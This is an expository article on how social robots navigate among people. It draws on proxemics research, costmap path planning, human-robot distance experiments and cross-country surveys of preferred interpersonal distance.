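# Teaching robots the unwritten rules of personal space across cultures

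## Unwritten spacing rules and the robots that meet them

Social robot navigation is the part of robotics that deals with machines moving among people, such as delivery robots in hospitals and hotels, cleaning machines in stations, and small carts on pavements. People in these places already follow unwritten rules about how far apart to stay and which side to pass on. These rules vary from place to place, and few people could state them. Engineers who want a robot to fit in have therefore turned to an older field, proxemics, which McCall (2024) describes in the encyclopedia entry *Proxemics* as the study of how people use and experience the space between them when they interact.

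Suppose a delivery robot and a visitor who has never seen it before are approaching each other in a hospital corridor 2.4 metres wide. The robot is 60 centimetres across and the visitor about 50 at the shoulders. In the next few seconds, the robot's software has to decide which side to pass on, how much space to leave, how fast to go and how early to turn, since a late turn gives the visitor no warning. If both drift towards the same wall, one has to yield.

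A robot can avoid hitting a visitor and still break the unwritten rules of spacing. If the robot and the visitor each stay ten centimetres from the wall on their own side of the corridor, the passing clearance (the smallest gap between two parties as one goes past the other) is 1.1 metres. An instruction not to hit anyone permits that clearance, but it also permits one of five centimetres. It lets the robot pass on the left or the right, swerve at the last moment, or stop dead in the middle of the corridor so that the visitor has to edge round it. The visitor would object to several of these behaviours.

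### Hall's four zones

The best-known numbers for the space between people come from the American anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who coined the word proxemics. Hall (1966), in *The Hidden Dimension*, began by asking how many distinct levels the voice has between a whisper at close range and a shout across a field. The linguist George Trager stood still while Hall talked to him from different distances. Whenever they agreed that Hall's voice had shifted, they measured the distance and wrote a short description. This gave them eight distances. After watching people in social situations, Hall decided eight was too many and settled on four zones, each with a close and a far phase.

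| Zone | Close phase | Far phase | What Hall associated with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate | touching | 6–18 inches (15–46 cm) | comforting, love-making, wrestling |
| Personal | 1.5–2.5 feet (46–76 cm) | 2.5–4 feet (76 cm–1.2 m) | talk about personal matters |
| Social | 4–7 feet (1.2–2.1 m) | 7–12 feet (2.1–3.7 m) | working together, casual gatherings, formal business |
| Public | 12–25 feet (3.7–7.6 m) | 25 feet (7.6 m) or more | speeches, important public figures |

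Hall set the boundaries between distances at the points where what people can sense or reach changes. Intimate distance extends about as far as a person can feel the warmth of another's body. Personal distance ends where two people with their arms stretched out can just touch fingers; beyond that, neither can easily get hold of the other. Hall also observed that distance can affect social obligations. He wrote that a receptionist who sits less than ten feet from a visitor is virtually compelled to talk, while one who sits farther away can keep typing without seeming rude.

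Hall based the zones on observations of and interviews with healthy middle-class adults, mainly natives of the northeastern seaboard of the United States. Many worked in business or the professions, and all belonged to what he called a noncontact group, whose members stand further apart and touch less. He warned that his generalisations did not represent human behaviour in general, or even American behaviour in general, and called them a first approximation. He added that noise, dim light and anger bring people closer together. He hoped architects and city planners would learn from the book that spatial needs differ between cultures, which is nearly the opposite of treating the four distances as constants.

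Roboticists borrowed Hall's numbers anyway. *A personalized robot companion?* (Syrdal, Koay and colleagues, 2007) explains why this is risky. Later researchers had trouble reproducing Hall's measurements in experiments and in the field, and Hall offered no theory for working out the right distance in a new situation. Passing someone in a corridor is one such situation, because most of Hall's cases involve people who have stopped to deal with one another. A robot that kept four feet from every stranger, because social distance starts there, could not pass anyone in the hospital corridor without scraping the wall.

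### Habit, convention and norm

Hall described the way people hold each other's gaze in formal conversation as "culturally conditioned and entirely arbitrary", yet binding on everyone concerned. Philosophers have since developed separate accounts of arbitrariness and binding force, and the difference matters to anyone who wants a robot to copy what people do.

A habit is what people regularly do. The hospital's staff may walk along the window side of the corridor because they like the light, but nobody relies on this or minds when a colleague walks along the other wall.

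David Lewis argued in *Convention* (1969) that a convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people want their choices to fit together and more than one combination would work. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both keep right or both keep left, but they block each other if one keeps right and the other keeps left. Each keeps right because they expect the other to, and would keep left in a place where people kept left. Conventions need little policing, because anyone who breaks one makes things harder for themselves.

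Cristina Bicchieri's *The Grammar of Society* (2006) defines a social norm as a rule that people follow only if they expect enough others to follow it and also think enough others believe they ought to. Suppose a stranger is sitting at the sunny end of an otherwise empty bench. A newcomer could get some sun by sitting right beside her, but he doesn't, because he expects that she would resent it and that other people would take her side. He follows the rule against his own interest because of a sense of what people owe each other. The same rule can be both a convention and a social norm. Keeping right in a crowded station is a convention, but a person who walks against the stream also gets angry looks.

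A camera on a corridor ceiling would record habits, conventions and norms all as paths across the floor. The paths alone do not show whether people keep to the window for the light (a habit), because others do (a convention), or because someone would object if they did not (a norm). A robot that ignores a habit does no harm, but it blocks the way if it ignores a convention and gives offence if it ignores a norm.

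### Rules that people cannot state

Asking people for the rules works badly. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, gave the reason in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966): "we can know more than we can tell." For example, a person can pick out an acquaintance's face among thousands without being able to say how. A tacit norm is a rule that people follow and expect others to follow, although most of them cannot state it precisely. Hall put spacing in this category. He wrote that most of the sensing of distance happens outside awareness; people feel that someone is too close but cannot say whether voice, stance or distance gave them the feeling. The MIT Press Reader's *Proxemics 101* similarly observes that people notice the adjustments they make when speaking in public only when those adjustments cause a problem.

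One way to find an unwritten rule is to break it on purpose. The psychologists Nancy Jo Felipe and Robert Sommer did this in a series of experiments published in 1966 as *Invasions of Personal Space*. They treated sitting too close to another person as the violation of a norm and measured what followed. They began in the summer of 1963 at a mental hospital, both indoors and on the grounds. An intruder sat down too close to a patient, and the researchers mainly recorded how long the patient then stayed in his seat.

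The researchers then moved to the study hall of a large university library. *Race, Sex, Distance, and Position Effects on Personal Space Invasion* (Webber, 1973) describes a room with fourteen large tables in two rows, with six chairs to a table. The experimenter looked for the first woman sitting alone with at least one book in front of her, sat at her table at one of five distances chosen in advance, and did not try to talk to her. The session ended when the reader left or after thirty minutes. Leaving was the clearest reaction, and many readers showed subtler signs of discomfort. The chapter *Proxemics* in *The Language of Space* (Lawson, 2001) reports that the most effective intrusion was to take the chair next to the reader and then move it closer.

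No library forbids a reader to take an empty chair at a table for six, but the fact that the women packed up their books and left is evidence that the intruder had broken an unwritten rule. Reactions like theirs are almost the only evidence available for such rules. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication*, a review, points out that anyone can measure the distance between two bodies, but personal space is subjective, and researchers can verify it only afterwards, from how people react when someone enters it.

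However, intrusion experiments are good evidence that a boundary exists but rather poor evidence of where it is. In Webber's experiment, with 26 white women in a university library, how long a reader stayed depended on the intruder's race and sex in combination with the distance, so the same chair could be tolerable or not depending on who took it. Demian (1978), in *Invasions of personal space*, placed intruders one, two or five feet away and recorded glances, blocking gestures, leaning, turning, moving away and the time until people left. She found none of the relationships that earlier work had led her to predict, though people did show a greater variety of these reactions at one foot than at five. Leaving also doesn't prove that the reader thought she had been wronged, which Bicchieri's definition requires, because she may just have felt uneasy. McCall lists both discomfort and anger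 among the usual responses to a stranger who stands needlessly close, and anger is the better sign of a norm.

### How a robot plans a path

A robot cannot act on "too close" until someone defines it as a number and puts that number in the robot's software. Designs differ, but most have the same few parts.

The first is a map, usually a grid that marks each small square of floor as free, blocked or unknown. Engineers commonly make it by driving the robot around the building while a laser scanner measures the distance to the walls. When the robot is at work, the software compares new scans with the map to find the robot's position, and adds anything that wasn't there before, such as a trolley or a visitor.

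The software uses this to build a costmap, a grid of the surroundings in which each cell holds a penalty for being there. With cells five centimetres wide, twenty metres of the hospital corridor take up 19,200 cells. Cells inside a wall have a penalty so high that no path may enter them. Cells beside the wall have a lower penalty, which keeps the robot from scraping the wall.

A planner then searches for the lowest-cost path to the goal. Many robots run two planners. A global planner finds the route through the building, and a local planner chooses several times a second how fast to drive and how sharply to turn next.

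If the costmap represents the visitor as an ordinary obstacle, it blocks only the cells she occupies, perhaps with a thin margin, and the lowest-cost path runs just past her elbow. To prevent this, engineers add a social cost, a number that penalizes a path for coming near people or otherwise disturbing them.

In a toy example, changing that number changes the robot's route. Suppose the direct path crosses 40 cells, ten of them near the visitor, while a wider path crosses 46 cells, none near her. Each cell adds 1 to a path's total, and the planner picks the path with the lower total. With a penalty of 0.5 for each cell near a person, the direct path totals 45 and the wider one 46, so the robot passes close to her. With a penalty of 1, the direct path totals 50, so the robot takes the wider one. The planner works correctly in both cases, and the mathematics of the search gives no reason to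 prefer either penalty.

A costmap suits some of the corridor's open questions better than others. The reach of the social cost determines the gap. A lopsided cost can determine the side, since a higher cost on the visitor's right pushes an oncoming robot towards its own right. Timing and yielding are harder to express as the cost of a place, because they depend on what the visitor is about to do and what she expects of the robot. Engineers have to handle those in the local planner, with some prediction of how she will move.

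### Safety, comfort and compliance

"Too close" can also mean different problems. One is physical safety, the risk that the robot injures someone. If it follows thirty centimetres behind the visitor and needs half a metre to stop, it will run into her heels when she stops to read a sign. Its stopping distance depends on its speed, weight and brakes, regardless of the country.

Syrdal and colleagues measured how close people felt comfortable letting a robot come. The robot drove across a living room towards each of 33 staff and students of the University of Hertfordshire, who pressed a button when they did not want it any nearer. In some trials the press stopped the robot, and in others it only recorded the preference. The participants let a mechanical-looking robot come closer than a humanoid one. They also let it come closer when they had to search under cups on its tray than when they only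 talked to it. Twelve of them came back over several weeks, and by the fifth week they allowed a closer approach than in the first two. Their comfort had changed even though the robot was as physically dangerous as before.

Norm compliance differs from both safety and comfort. A robot that stops at a lift door ahead of five people queuing, a metre and a half from the nearest, endangers and crowds nobody, but it has jumped the queue. The packed lift that Hall described is the reverse case. The riders, who keep their hands at their sides and fix their eyes on infinity, are pressed together and ill at ease, but none has done anything wrong. When Syrdal and colleagues ask that a robot do its work without upsetting or disturbing the people it meets, they cover comfort and compliance in one phrase. A designer can achieve one without the other, since a robot that people find comfortable after five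 weeks may still be pushing in front of them.

### Where the numbers could come from

Someone has to set the side a robot keeps to, the clearance it leaves and the penalty it applies. One option is a fixed default rule for use everywhere. A manufacturer might program its robots to keep right and leave 80 centimetres where there is room, and ship the same software to Leeds and Osaka.

Local calibration keeps the form of such a rule but sets a few of its parameters from data or judgments gathered where the robot works. A technician could spend a week measuring how people pass each other in the robot's corridor, or ask the staff to rate trial passes, and then adjust the robot's passing side and clearance to match.

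Robots can learn spacing rules from demonstrations, without engineers writing the rules down first. The demonstrations are recorded paths of people, or of a robot steered by a person. From these, a program learns either a way of scoring paths that favors the recorded ones or the movements themselves.

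## Personal space and passing clearance

Personal space is the area around a person that a stranger cannot enter without causing discomfort. Researchers have used the term for at least three distances: the distance people choose for a conversation or a shared task, the distance at which an approach becomes unpleasant, and the gap people accept when someone passes them. Researchers need to choose which one to measure before they study how people move in a robot's corridor. A delivery robot mostly needs the third, passing clearance, but most experiments with robots have measured approaches.

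Lauckner, Kobiela and Manzey (2014), in *Hey robot, please step back!*, measured comfortable distances for both frontal approach and passing, with the same people and robot. In a mock hallway at Bosch, 35 people used a gamepad that could only start and stop a prototype hospital transporter. In some trials it drove straight at them, and they stopped it just before they felt uncomfortable. In others it drove past, and they stood as close to its path as they could without discomfort. The average gap was 77 centimetres in front and 40 centimetres at the side. Men let the robot come closer than women did from the front, but not at the side.

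The choice between those two figures can decide whether a robot moves at all. In a corridor 1.6 metres wide, a robot 60 centimetres wide and a visitor 50 centimetres wide have 50 centimetres between them when both keep against opposite walls. A robot that requires 40 centimetres of clearance can pass, while one that requires 77 has to wait for the visitor to leave.

The distance people keep during a joint activity depends on the activity. In *Should a small robot have a small personal space?* (Lehmann, Rojik and Hoffmann, 2020), 40 people walked up to a small humanoid robot and read the instructions on its chest, stopping 48 centimetres away on average. Smaller print would presumably have brought them closer. Oechsner and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish the protective space next to the body from the spaces people use for social interaction.

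### Stop-distance tests, ratings and tracking

In a stop-distance test, one party approaches the other until the participant calls a halt. Obaid, Sandoval and colleagues (2016), in *Stop! That is Close Enough*, ran one with 22 New Zealanders and Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall. Each participant called the robot over and said "Stop" when it reached a comfortable distance. A hidden operator stopped it less than a second later. At its walking speed of 16 centimetres a second, even a half-second delay brings the robot eight centimetres closer, which matters when the whole distance may be only fifty centimetres.

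Researchers also disagree about which points to measure between, so the same encounter would give different distances in different studies. Obaid and colleagues measured from the toe of the robot's right foot to a mark on the floor where the participant stood or sat. Lauckner and colleagues used the robot's laser scanner to measure the gap between its shell and the person's belly or hip. Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2027), in *CALM*, measured from the centre of the robot to the centre of the participant's chair.

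Michael Walters and colleagues at the University of Hertfordshire found that people let a robot come within 88 centimetres of them on average. However, Lauckner and colleagues point out that the robot would not go closer than 50 centimetres, and that about 40% of the participants let it reach that limit. Some of them might have accepted a shorter distance, so the true average is probably lower.

In rating studies, the experimenter sets the distance and the participant scores it. The scores form a curve rather than a threshold, so someone still has to decide which score is good enough. Participants can rate videos, which are cheap, but *Socially Acceptable Behaviour for Robots Approaching Humans using an Adaptable Personal Space* cites a comparison in which the results of live and video trials agreed only 60–80% of the time on where the robot should stop.

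Tracking records where people choose to move. Lehmann and colleagues used a depth camera to find the shortest distance between points on the person's head and waist and points on the robot. This method suits a tacit norm because people don't have to think about their comfort. But their paths also depend on the space available, and in a narrow corridor the walls determine much of where they walk.

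Measures of personal space can disagree even within a single experiment. Gao and colleagues had a humanoid robot approach 41 seated people in two rooms, one half as wide as the other. In the narrow room, 36 of the 41 felt more constrained, comfort scores were slightly lower and pupils were wider, but the stopping distance did not detectably change. A designer relying only on the questionnaires would therefore make the robot keep farther away, although the stopping distances give no reason to do so.

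### Front, back and sides

Hall's zones are circles, and many planners still use circles because they are easy to compute. Leslie Hayduk's *The Shape of Personal Space* (1981) is usually cited for an egg-shaped zone with more room in front than behind. Nahum, Edan and Oron-Gilad (2025), in *Advancing a taxonomy for proxemics in robot social navigation*, list two other shapes. An ellipse comes from models of walking crowds, and a lopsided shape, narrower on the side of the dominant hand, comes from an experiment in which people walked round an obstacle.

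In 1965, the social psychologists Michael Argyle and Janet Dean proposed that two people keep the intimacy of an encounter in balance. Eye contact and closeness both add to intimacy, so when one increases, people reduce the other. They tested this with gaze and found the expected trade-off. This would explain the egg shape of personal space, since people would need more distance from someone in front of them, who can meet their eyes, than from someone behind. *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2021) cites a virtual-reality experiment that fits this account, in which people kept further from the front of a virtual figure when its eyes followed them.

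In other experiments, people instead wanted more room behind them. The usual explanation is that they cannot see what is happening there, and the uncertainty makes them uneasy. Both explanations can be true, since a person can dislike both being stared at up close and hearing footsteps behind them. Which matters more should depend on whether the other party is approaching to interact or just passing. A passing robot that makes no eye contact creates little intimacy to balance, so uncertainty ought to matter more.

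### A robot passing a standing person

Neggers and colleagues tested how comfortable people felt when a robot drove past them. Twenty people stood one at a time on a marked spot in a laboratory in Eindhoven while Pepper, a humanoid 1.2 metres tall, drove past at 0.35 metres a second. It passed in front, behind, on the left or on the right, in either direction, with its centre 50, 70 or 90 centimetres from the person's centre. Participants scored their comfort from 1 to 7 after each of the 24 passes. Another 21 people did the same with a plain transport vehicle, at distances ten centimetres larger because the vehicle was broader.

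Comfort rose with distance for both robots. Pepper's comfort ratings averaged 5.47 when it passed in front of participants and 4.19 when it passed behind them, while the vehicle's averaged 5.36 and 4.87. Ratings were about the same for passes on the left and right. Some participants said they could hear the robot behind them and feel the floor vibrate, but could not tell where it was going.

The researchers then fitted a curve to the scores for each side:

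C = 1 + a₀ (1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²))

Here C is comfort and d is the distance between centres in centimetres. Comfort is 1, the worst score, at zero distance. It rises with distance towards a maximum of 1 + a₀, and σ sets the distance over which it rises. Setting C to 5 and solving for d gives the distance at which each robot gets a fairly good score.

| Side of the person | Pepper: a₀, σ | Pepper: distance for a score of 5 | Vehicle: a₀, σ | Vehicle: distance for a score of 5 |
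|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 6.15, 41.5 | 60 cm | 5.62, 44.1 | 70 cm |
| Right | 6.15, 47.3 | 69 cm | 5.39, 46.1 | 76 cm |
| Left | 6.04, 49.5 | 73 cm | 5.39, 47.2 | 78 cm |
| Back | 3.92, 35.7 | never | 4.58, 39.1 | 80 cm |

Most of the extra room the vehicle seems to need is its own width. Pepper is 48 centimetres wide, the vehicle is 65, and the participants' shoulders averaged about 41. Subtracting half of each body's width from the distance between centres leaves a gap on the right of about 24 centimetres for Pepper and 23 for the vehicle. A planner that stores distances between centres would therefore need new numbers for every new robot, but one that stores clearances might not.

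Pepper's curves describe the distances the researchers tested and are a poor guide much beyond them, so the "never" in the table should not be taken literally. The curve for the back levels off at 4.92, so according to the formula no distance behind a person would be rated 5. The curve for the front levels off at 7.15, although the scale stops at 7.

Measuring distance between centres also slightly favours passes in front. People are thinner from front to back than across the shoulders, so the same 70 centimetres leaves a wider gap in front than at the side. It also leaves a wider gap behind, yet people liked passes from behind least, so that dislike is not an artefact of the measurement.

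Neggers and colleagues turned the curves into a map of comfort around the person that can go into a costmap almost unchanged. The shape of personal space depends on the minimum comfort score the designer sets. At 3.80 it is roughly round, but at 5.55 it extends further behind the person, the opposite of the egg shape. Gao and colleagues, who had measured only frontal approaches, extended their boundary to the side and rear using proportions from an earlier model (1 in front, 0.67 at the side and 0.50 behind). A cleaning robot using those proportions would pass close behind people, where the Eindhoven participants minded most.

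The participants stood still, knew that a robot was coming and had nothing else to do. Neggers and colleagues expect that someone walking also needs room in front. They compared their scores with those from hallway experiments in which people walked. The curve was the same, but the walkers were slightly more comfortable, perhaps because they felt free to step aside.

### Experience, size and approach

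Distances measured between people do not apply unchanged to robots. Joosse, Lohse and colleagues (2021), in *Making Appearances*, found people more lenient when a robot broke a social norm than when a person did. Preferred distance also varies between individuals. Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, had people approach a robot, and had the robot approach them, either by itself or under an operator's control. Pet owners and people with experience of robots kept less distance, while people who scored high on neuroticism or disliked robots kept more. When the robot's head faced them, women kept further away, as Argyle and Dean's account predicts, but men came closer.

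Experience with robots has the most consistent effect on distance. Obaid and colleagues also found shorter distances among people who had dealt with robots before. In Lauckner and colleagues' hallway experiment, the frontal distance at the higher speed fell from 82 to 73 centimetres between the first trial and its repeat in a half-hour session. Hospital staff who meet a robot every day will probably tolerate a smaller gap than newcomers in a laboratory, so a robot that adapts to the staff may well crowd a first-time visitor.

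The effect of robot size is less clear. If people scaled personal space to the robot, Nao's personal zone would run from 16 to 42 centimetres. Lehmann and colleagues found an average of 48 centimetres, so most people did not scale it down fully, although the researchers had raised the robot on a platform to near eye level. Obaid and colleagues put Nao on the floor, and participants walked to within 50 centimetres of it when it stood and 35 when it sat. Yet Neggers and colleagues cite an experiment in which older people stopped a small humanoid, which Lehmann and colleagues identify as a Nao, at 160 to 180 centimetres. In Obaid and colleagues' study, the robot started 170 centimetres away, so participants could not have chosen a distance of 180 centimetres.

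Distance also depends on who approaches. In one of Walters's experiments, people walked to within 71 centimetres of a robot on average but stopped it at 88 when it approached them, though the robot's built-in limit makes the comparison uncertain. Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2009), in *An empirical framework for human-robot proxemics*, proposed a scheme for combining the effects of several factors on distance, which others could extend with new factors and updated values. Walters's average across six experiments was 57 centimetres, but Lauckner and colleagues object that these experiments used different measuring techniques, participants and settings, so the average may not describe any particular encounter.

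Pooling such results in a meta-analysis does not fix their flaws. For theirs, *How much distance do humans keep towards robots?*, Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) had to get some of the information by email or estimate it from the figures and text of the original articles, according to the data record. They also found that few researchers had looked at context. *Personal space in human-robot interaction at work* (Leichtmann, Lottermoser and colleagues, 2022) addressed this gap with an experiment in which a manufacturing robot approached 72 people in corridors of different sizes, with and without a mental task to keep them busy. Neither corridor size nor the task directly changed the distance people kept. However, small corridors and hard tasks made people more aroused and less in control, and people who felt that way kept more distance. Distances again fell with experience.

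### Changing lanes early

Two people approaching each other in a corridor usually choose sides well before they pass. In *Evaluation of Passing Distance for Social Robots*, Pacchierotti, Christensen and Jensfelt (2006) programmed a robot to do the same by starting to move right when a person was six metres away. Ten people walked towards it in a corridor 2.5 metres wide and rated passing distances of 20, 30 and 40 centimetres. The widest scored best, at 4.25 out of 5. But some fast walkers thought the robot moved aside more than necessary, and one said that it "was paying too much attention to him".

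At the smaller gaps, people had often left enough room already, so the robot turned only slightly or not at all, and they complained that it was ignoring them. They described the 40-centimetre pass as a clear reaction to their presence. That visible reaction, and not the extra space, may account for part of the pass's high score.

Twenty years later, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) studied the signal itself in *Look Further*. They work for Woven by Toyota, which planned to use delivery robots in the apartment buildings of Woven City, a test town near Mount Fuji. In a pilot with ten people, they tried reaction distances from two to ten metres. At two and four metres the swerve felt abrupt, at six the robot seemed uncomfortably close, and at ten some people were confused. The researchers chose eight metres.

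In the main study, 42 employees walked towards the robot in a mock hallway 1.6 metres wide. In one condition, the robot drove down the middle and moved to the left, the customary side in Japan, when the person was eight metres away. In the other three, it stayed on the left and kept its speed, slowed down or stopped when the person came within 1.2 metres. On seven-point scales, the early lane change scored 5.15 for safety and 5.49 for smoothness, better than every alternative. It also scored 5.43 for politeness, better than keeping speed or slowing down, but not reliably better than stopping. People did not walk faster when the robot changed lanes early. At a blind corner, where the robot could not see anyone eight metres away, the lane change brought no improvement.

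Extra space may explain part of this apparent benefit of timing. The robot ran 45 centimetres from the wall after changing lanes and 65 in the other conditions, so the early turn came with 20 centimetres of extra clearance, which is a lot in a narrow hallway. On the Eindhoven curve for the side, going from 70 centimetres between centres to 90 raises comfort by about a point. The pilot is better evidence for timing, because some people there were uneasy even about a robot that had kept to the side from the start, as they could not tell whether it might suddenly change position.

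The eight-metre distance depends on the robot as well as on people. This robot could move sideways at no more than 0.2 metres a second, so the 35-centimetre shift from the middle of the hallway took at least 1.75 seconds. With the robot driving at 0.4 metres a second and a person walking towards it at 1.2, they close a two-metre gap in 1.25 seconds. A robot that started moving aside only at two metres would still be doing so when they met. Starting at eight metres gives it five seconds. A more agile robot could probably start later.

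People may judge distance and timing together. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) cites evidence that people prefer a wider gap when a robot moves faster, and that pedestrians' comfort near e-scooters varies with the projected time to collision, or how long the two would take to collide if neither changed course. Lauckner and colleagues found no effect of speed, but they compared only 0.6 and 0.8 metres a second. Nobody yet knows whether timing matters as much as distance, because the hallway experiments changed both together. To find out, someone would have to vary where the robot turns while keeping the final gap fixed. Until then, designers working with narrow corridors have good reason to try an earlier turn, which needs no extra width.

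### A boundary that moves

Many researchers now treat the edge of personal space as shifting with the situation, even during a single encounter. Gao and colleagues showed that a robot's posture can shift it. Their humanoid walked towards each seated person with its arms down or in one of three positions that reached 25, 35 or 45 centimetres forward. With its arms fully out, people stopped it 31 to 36 centimetres further away than with its arms down. That is less than the 45 centimetres the arms added, so people let the hands come closer than they had let the torso.

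With the robot's arms down, participants stopped it at 62 to 66 centimetres on average, but a robot that always goes to the average distance will come too close for many people. Gao and colleagues therefore calculated the distance at which 80% of participants had not yet stopped it. This ranged from 88 centimetres with the arms down to 1.47 metres with them fully extended. A robot that has to come within 1.10 metres of someone could stop at 1.47 metres, lower its arms and then continue. If it kept its arms out and applied the 88-centimetre rule, about 36% of people would have stopped it before it got there.

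Few experiments have tested the idea of a moving boundary. Nahum and colleagues, who argue for it, reviewed 34 experimental papers from 2020 to 2024 and sorted them by features of the robot, the human, the environment and the context. They listed eleven papers under a static boundary and one under a dynamic boundary. In 23 of the studies, the experimenters varied only one attribute, so they could not show how attributes such as speed and posture combine. Most studies took place in laboratories, only one was outdoors, and the participants were mainly young people or students. The review's table of human attributes lists no papers under "culture".

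## How close people stand in different countries

Hall thought culture was the main influence on how close people stand. He contrasted contact cultures, in which people stand closer together and touch more, with noncontact cultures, such as that of the Americans he had observed. He grouped cultures mostly by geography, placing southern Europe, Latin America and the Arab countries in the contact group and North America, northern Europe and Asia in the noncontact group. If he was right, a manufacturer could give each robot one of two distance settings, depending on where it will be used.

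### Early tests of Hall's division

Early tests supported the idea. Gokmen, Turen and colleagues (2020) summarise several of them in *National Preferred Interpersonal Distance Curbs the Spread of COVID-19*. Little (1968) found that Greeks and Italians had a narrower sense of personal space than Swedes, Scots and Americans. Watson (1970) studied foreign students in the United States and found that Arabs, Latin Americans and southeastern Europeans kept less space than North Americans, northern Europeans and Asians.

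These tests were weaker than they seem. Watson compared the averages of two groups of nationalities much like Hall's, and an average can hide a country that is in the wrong group. Many of the other early researchers also tested students at American universities, who may not stand the way people in their home countries do.

Later results were mixed. *Preferred Interpersonal Distances* (Sorokowska, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2017) lists one 1995 study of Europeans both among those that confirmed Hall's claims and among those that did not fully support them. It also reports that the evidence on Asia was contradictory and that nobody had examined spacing preferences in Africa.

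### A survey of 42 countries

Sorokowska and her colleagues then ran the largest test so far. In 2013 they gave the same paper questionnaire to 8,943 people at 53 sites in 42 countries. To reach ordinary residents rather than students, they recruited through advertisements, personal contacts and visits to shopping malls.

The questionnaire showed two human figures, A and B, at opposite ends of a scale from 0 to 220 centimetres. Participants imagined they were A and marked how close B could come before a conversation became uncomfortable. They did this for a stranger, an acquaintance and someone close to them. The researchers chose a drawing because it needed very little translation.

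The table shows the countries at both ends of the ranking for distance from strangers, and a few in between. MinnPost's *How we define 'personal space' varies from person to person* (2017) gives the order, and the distances are approximate readings from the survey's chart.

| Place (1 = closest) | Country | Distance to a stranger | Hall's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argentina | 80 cm | contact |
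| 2 | Peru | | contact |
| 3 | Bulgaria | | unclear |
| 4 | Ukraine | | unclear |
| 5 | Austria | | noncontact, if it goes with northern Europe |
| 13 | United States | 89 cm | noncontact |
| 14 | Germany | | noncontact |
| 38 | Uganda | over 120 cm | none |
| 39 | Turkey | over 120 cm | contact, if it goes with its Arab neighbours |
| 40 | Saudi Arabia | over 120 cm | contact |
| 41 | Hungary | over 120 cm | unclear |
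| 42 | Romania | 140 cm | unclear |

Hall's division is right about Latin America, at least for Argentina and Peru, but badly wrong about the Middle East. It would put Saudi Arabia near the top of the table, but Saudi Arabia is third from the bottom. Quartz's *Researchers quantified how close is too close to get to another person* reports that Saudis wanted more room from people they were close to than Argentinians wanted from strangers. Americans, Hall's own example of a noncontact people, ranked in the third of the table where people stand closest.

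Preferred distances also vary within southern Europe. In *Physical Spacing and Social Interaction Before the Global Pandemic*, Creighton, Capistrano and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the European part of the data with two of the original researchers. Greeks preferred to stand close, as Hall would have expected, but the Portuguese, like the Norwegians, Germans and Swiss, wanted about a metre or more from a stranger. Bulgaria and Romania are at opposite ends of the ranking despite sharing a long border.

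Short distances are not a sign of sociability either. Creighton and colleagues compared the distances with how often people in each country met friends, relatives and coworkers. Greeks, Russians and Poles liked to stand close but met others fairly rarely.

A country's place in the ranking also depends on who the other person is. Countries ranked in much the same order for acquaintances as for strangers, but in a different order for close people. Jarrett (2017) notes in *You're in my space! How preferred interpersonal distance varies across the world* that Romanians, who stood farthest from strangers, were among the closest with intimates, at about 50 centimetres. Norwegians were in the middle for strangers and the closest for intimates, at about 40 centimetres. A single label such as "contact" cannot describe a country like Romania. The distances for strangers are probably the relevant ones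 for robots, at least in the first weeks of use.

### Temperature, gender and age

Because geography was a poor predictor, Sorokowska and colleagues fitted a multilevel regression, which separates differences between people in the same country from differences between countries. Its eight predictors were age, gender, average yearly temperature, two measures of how common parasites are, population growth, favouritism towards one's own group, and the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of how developed a country is.

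| Predictor | Stranger | Acquaintance | Close person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra degree Celsius | −0.82 cm | no clear effect | +1.27 cm |
| Being a woman | +3.67 cm | +2.65 cm | no clear effect |
| Each extra year of age | no clear effect | +0.08 cm | +0.08 cm |

The other five predictors made no detectable difference to any of the distances.

According to these figures, people in a place 20 degrees warmer let strangers come 16 centimetres closer but keep intimates 25 centimetres further away, so the gap between the two distances is smaller. Sorokowska and colleagues suggest that people in cold countries may stand close to their intimates because it makes the cold easier to bear, or that people in hot countries may keep back because of infections. They have no direct evidence for either explanation, and the second is hard to reconcile with the finding that parasites made no difference.

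The temperature effect for strangers could be due to chance. Eight predictors and three distances make 24 tests, and about one of them should fall below the usual threshold of p = 0.05 by chance alone, so the p-value of 0.015 for strangers is weak evidence. The effect for close people, with a p-value below 0.001, is much harder to attribute to chance, but it matters less for robots. Chai, El Mossadeq and colleagues (2023), in *Recommended distances for physical distancing during COVID-19 pandemics*, describe the link between warmer temperatures and standing closer to strangers as an unconfirmed hypothesis. Saudi Arabia doesn't fit it, since the country is hot but people there keep a large distance from strangers.

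Hall's definition combines closeness with touch, but the two do not match very well and can apparently vary in opposite directions. *Affective interpersonal touch* surveyed more than 14,000 people in 45 countries about whether they had embraced, stroked, kissed or hugged their partner, friends and youngest child in the past week. It found that people in warmer countries used more kinds of affectionate touch. Yet people in warmer countries also wanted more distance from intimates during a conversation.

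The gender result was surprising because in most earlier studies women preferred shorter distances than men. The drawing didn't show person B's sex, so some women may have imagined a male stranger. The difference was especially large in Switzerland, Malaysia and Saudi Arabia, so an average for one of those countries would hide a large difference between the men and women a robot meets there.

### How far to trust the country figures

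Some of the samples are very small. Romania's place at the far end of the ranking depends on 56 people, of whom only 8 were men. Canada had 68 participants, and Uganda, Kenya, Greece and Indonesia had fewer than 100 each, while Croatia had 614.

Neither the shortage of men in the Romanian sample nor random error explains Romania's position. Women wanted only 3.67 centimetres more space than men, so the Romanian average would have been about one centimetre lower if the sample had the same share of women as the whole survey. Random error could be larger, but if Romanians vary as much as Croatians do, the average of 56 people should be within about 8 centimetres of the true average.

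A bigger worry is that those 56 people may not represent their country. The 53 sites were spread over 42 countries, so at least 31 countries had only one site. A figure labelled "Uganda" may describe the people a few researchers could reach in one city, and formulas for random error don't account for that.

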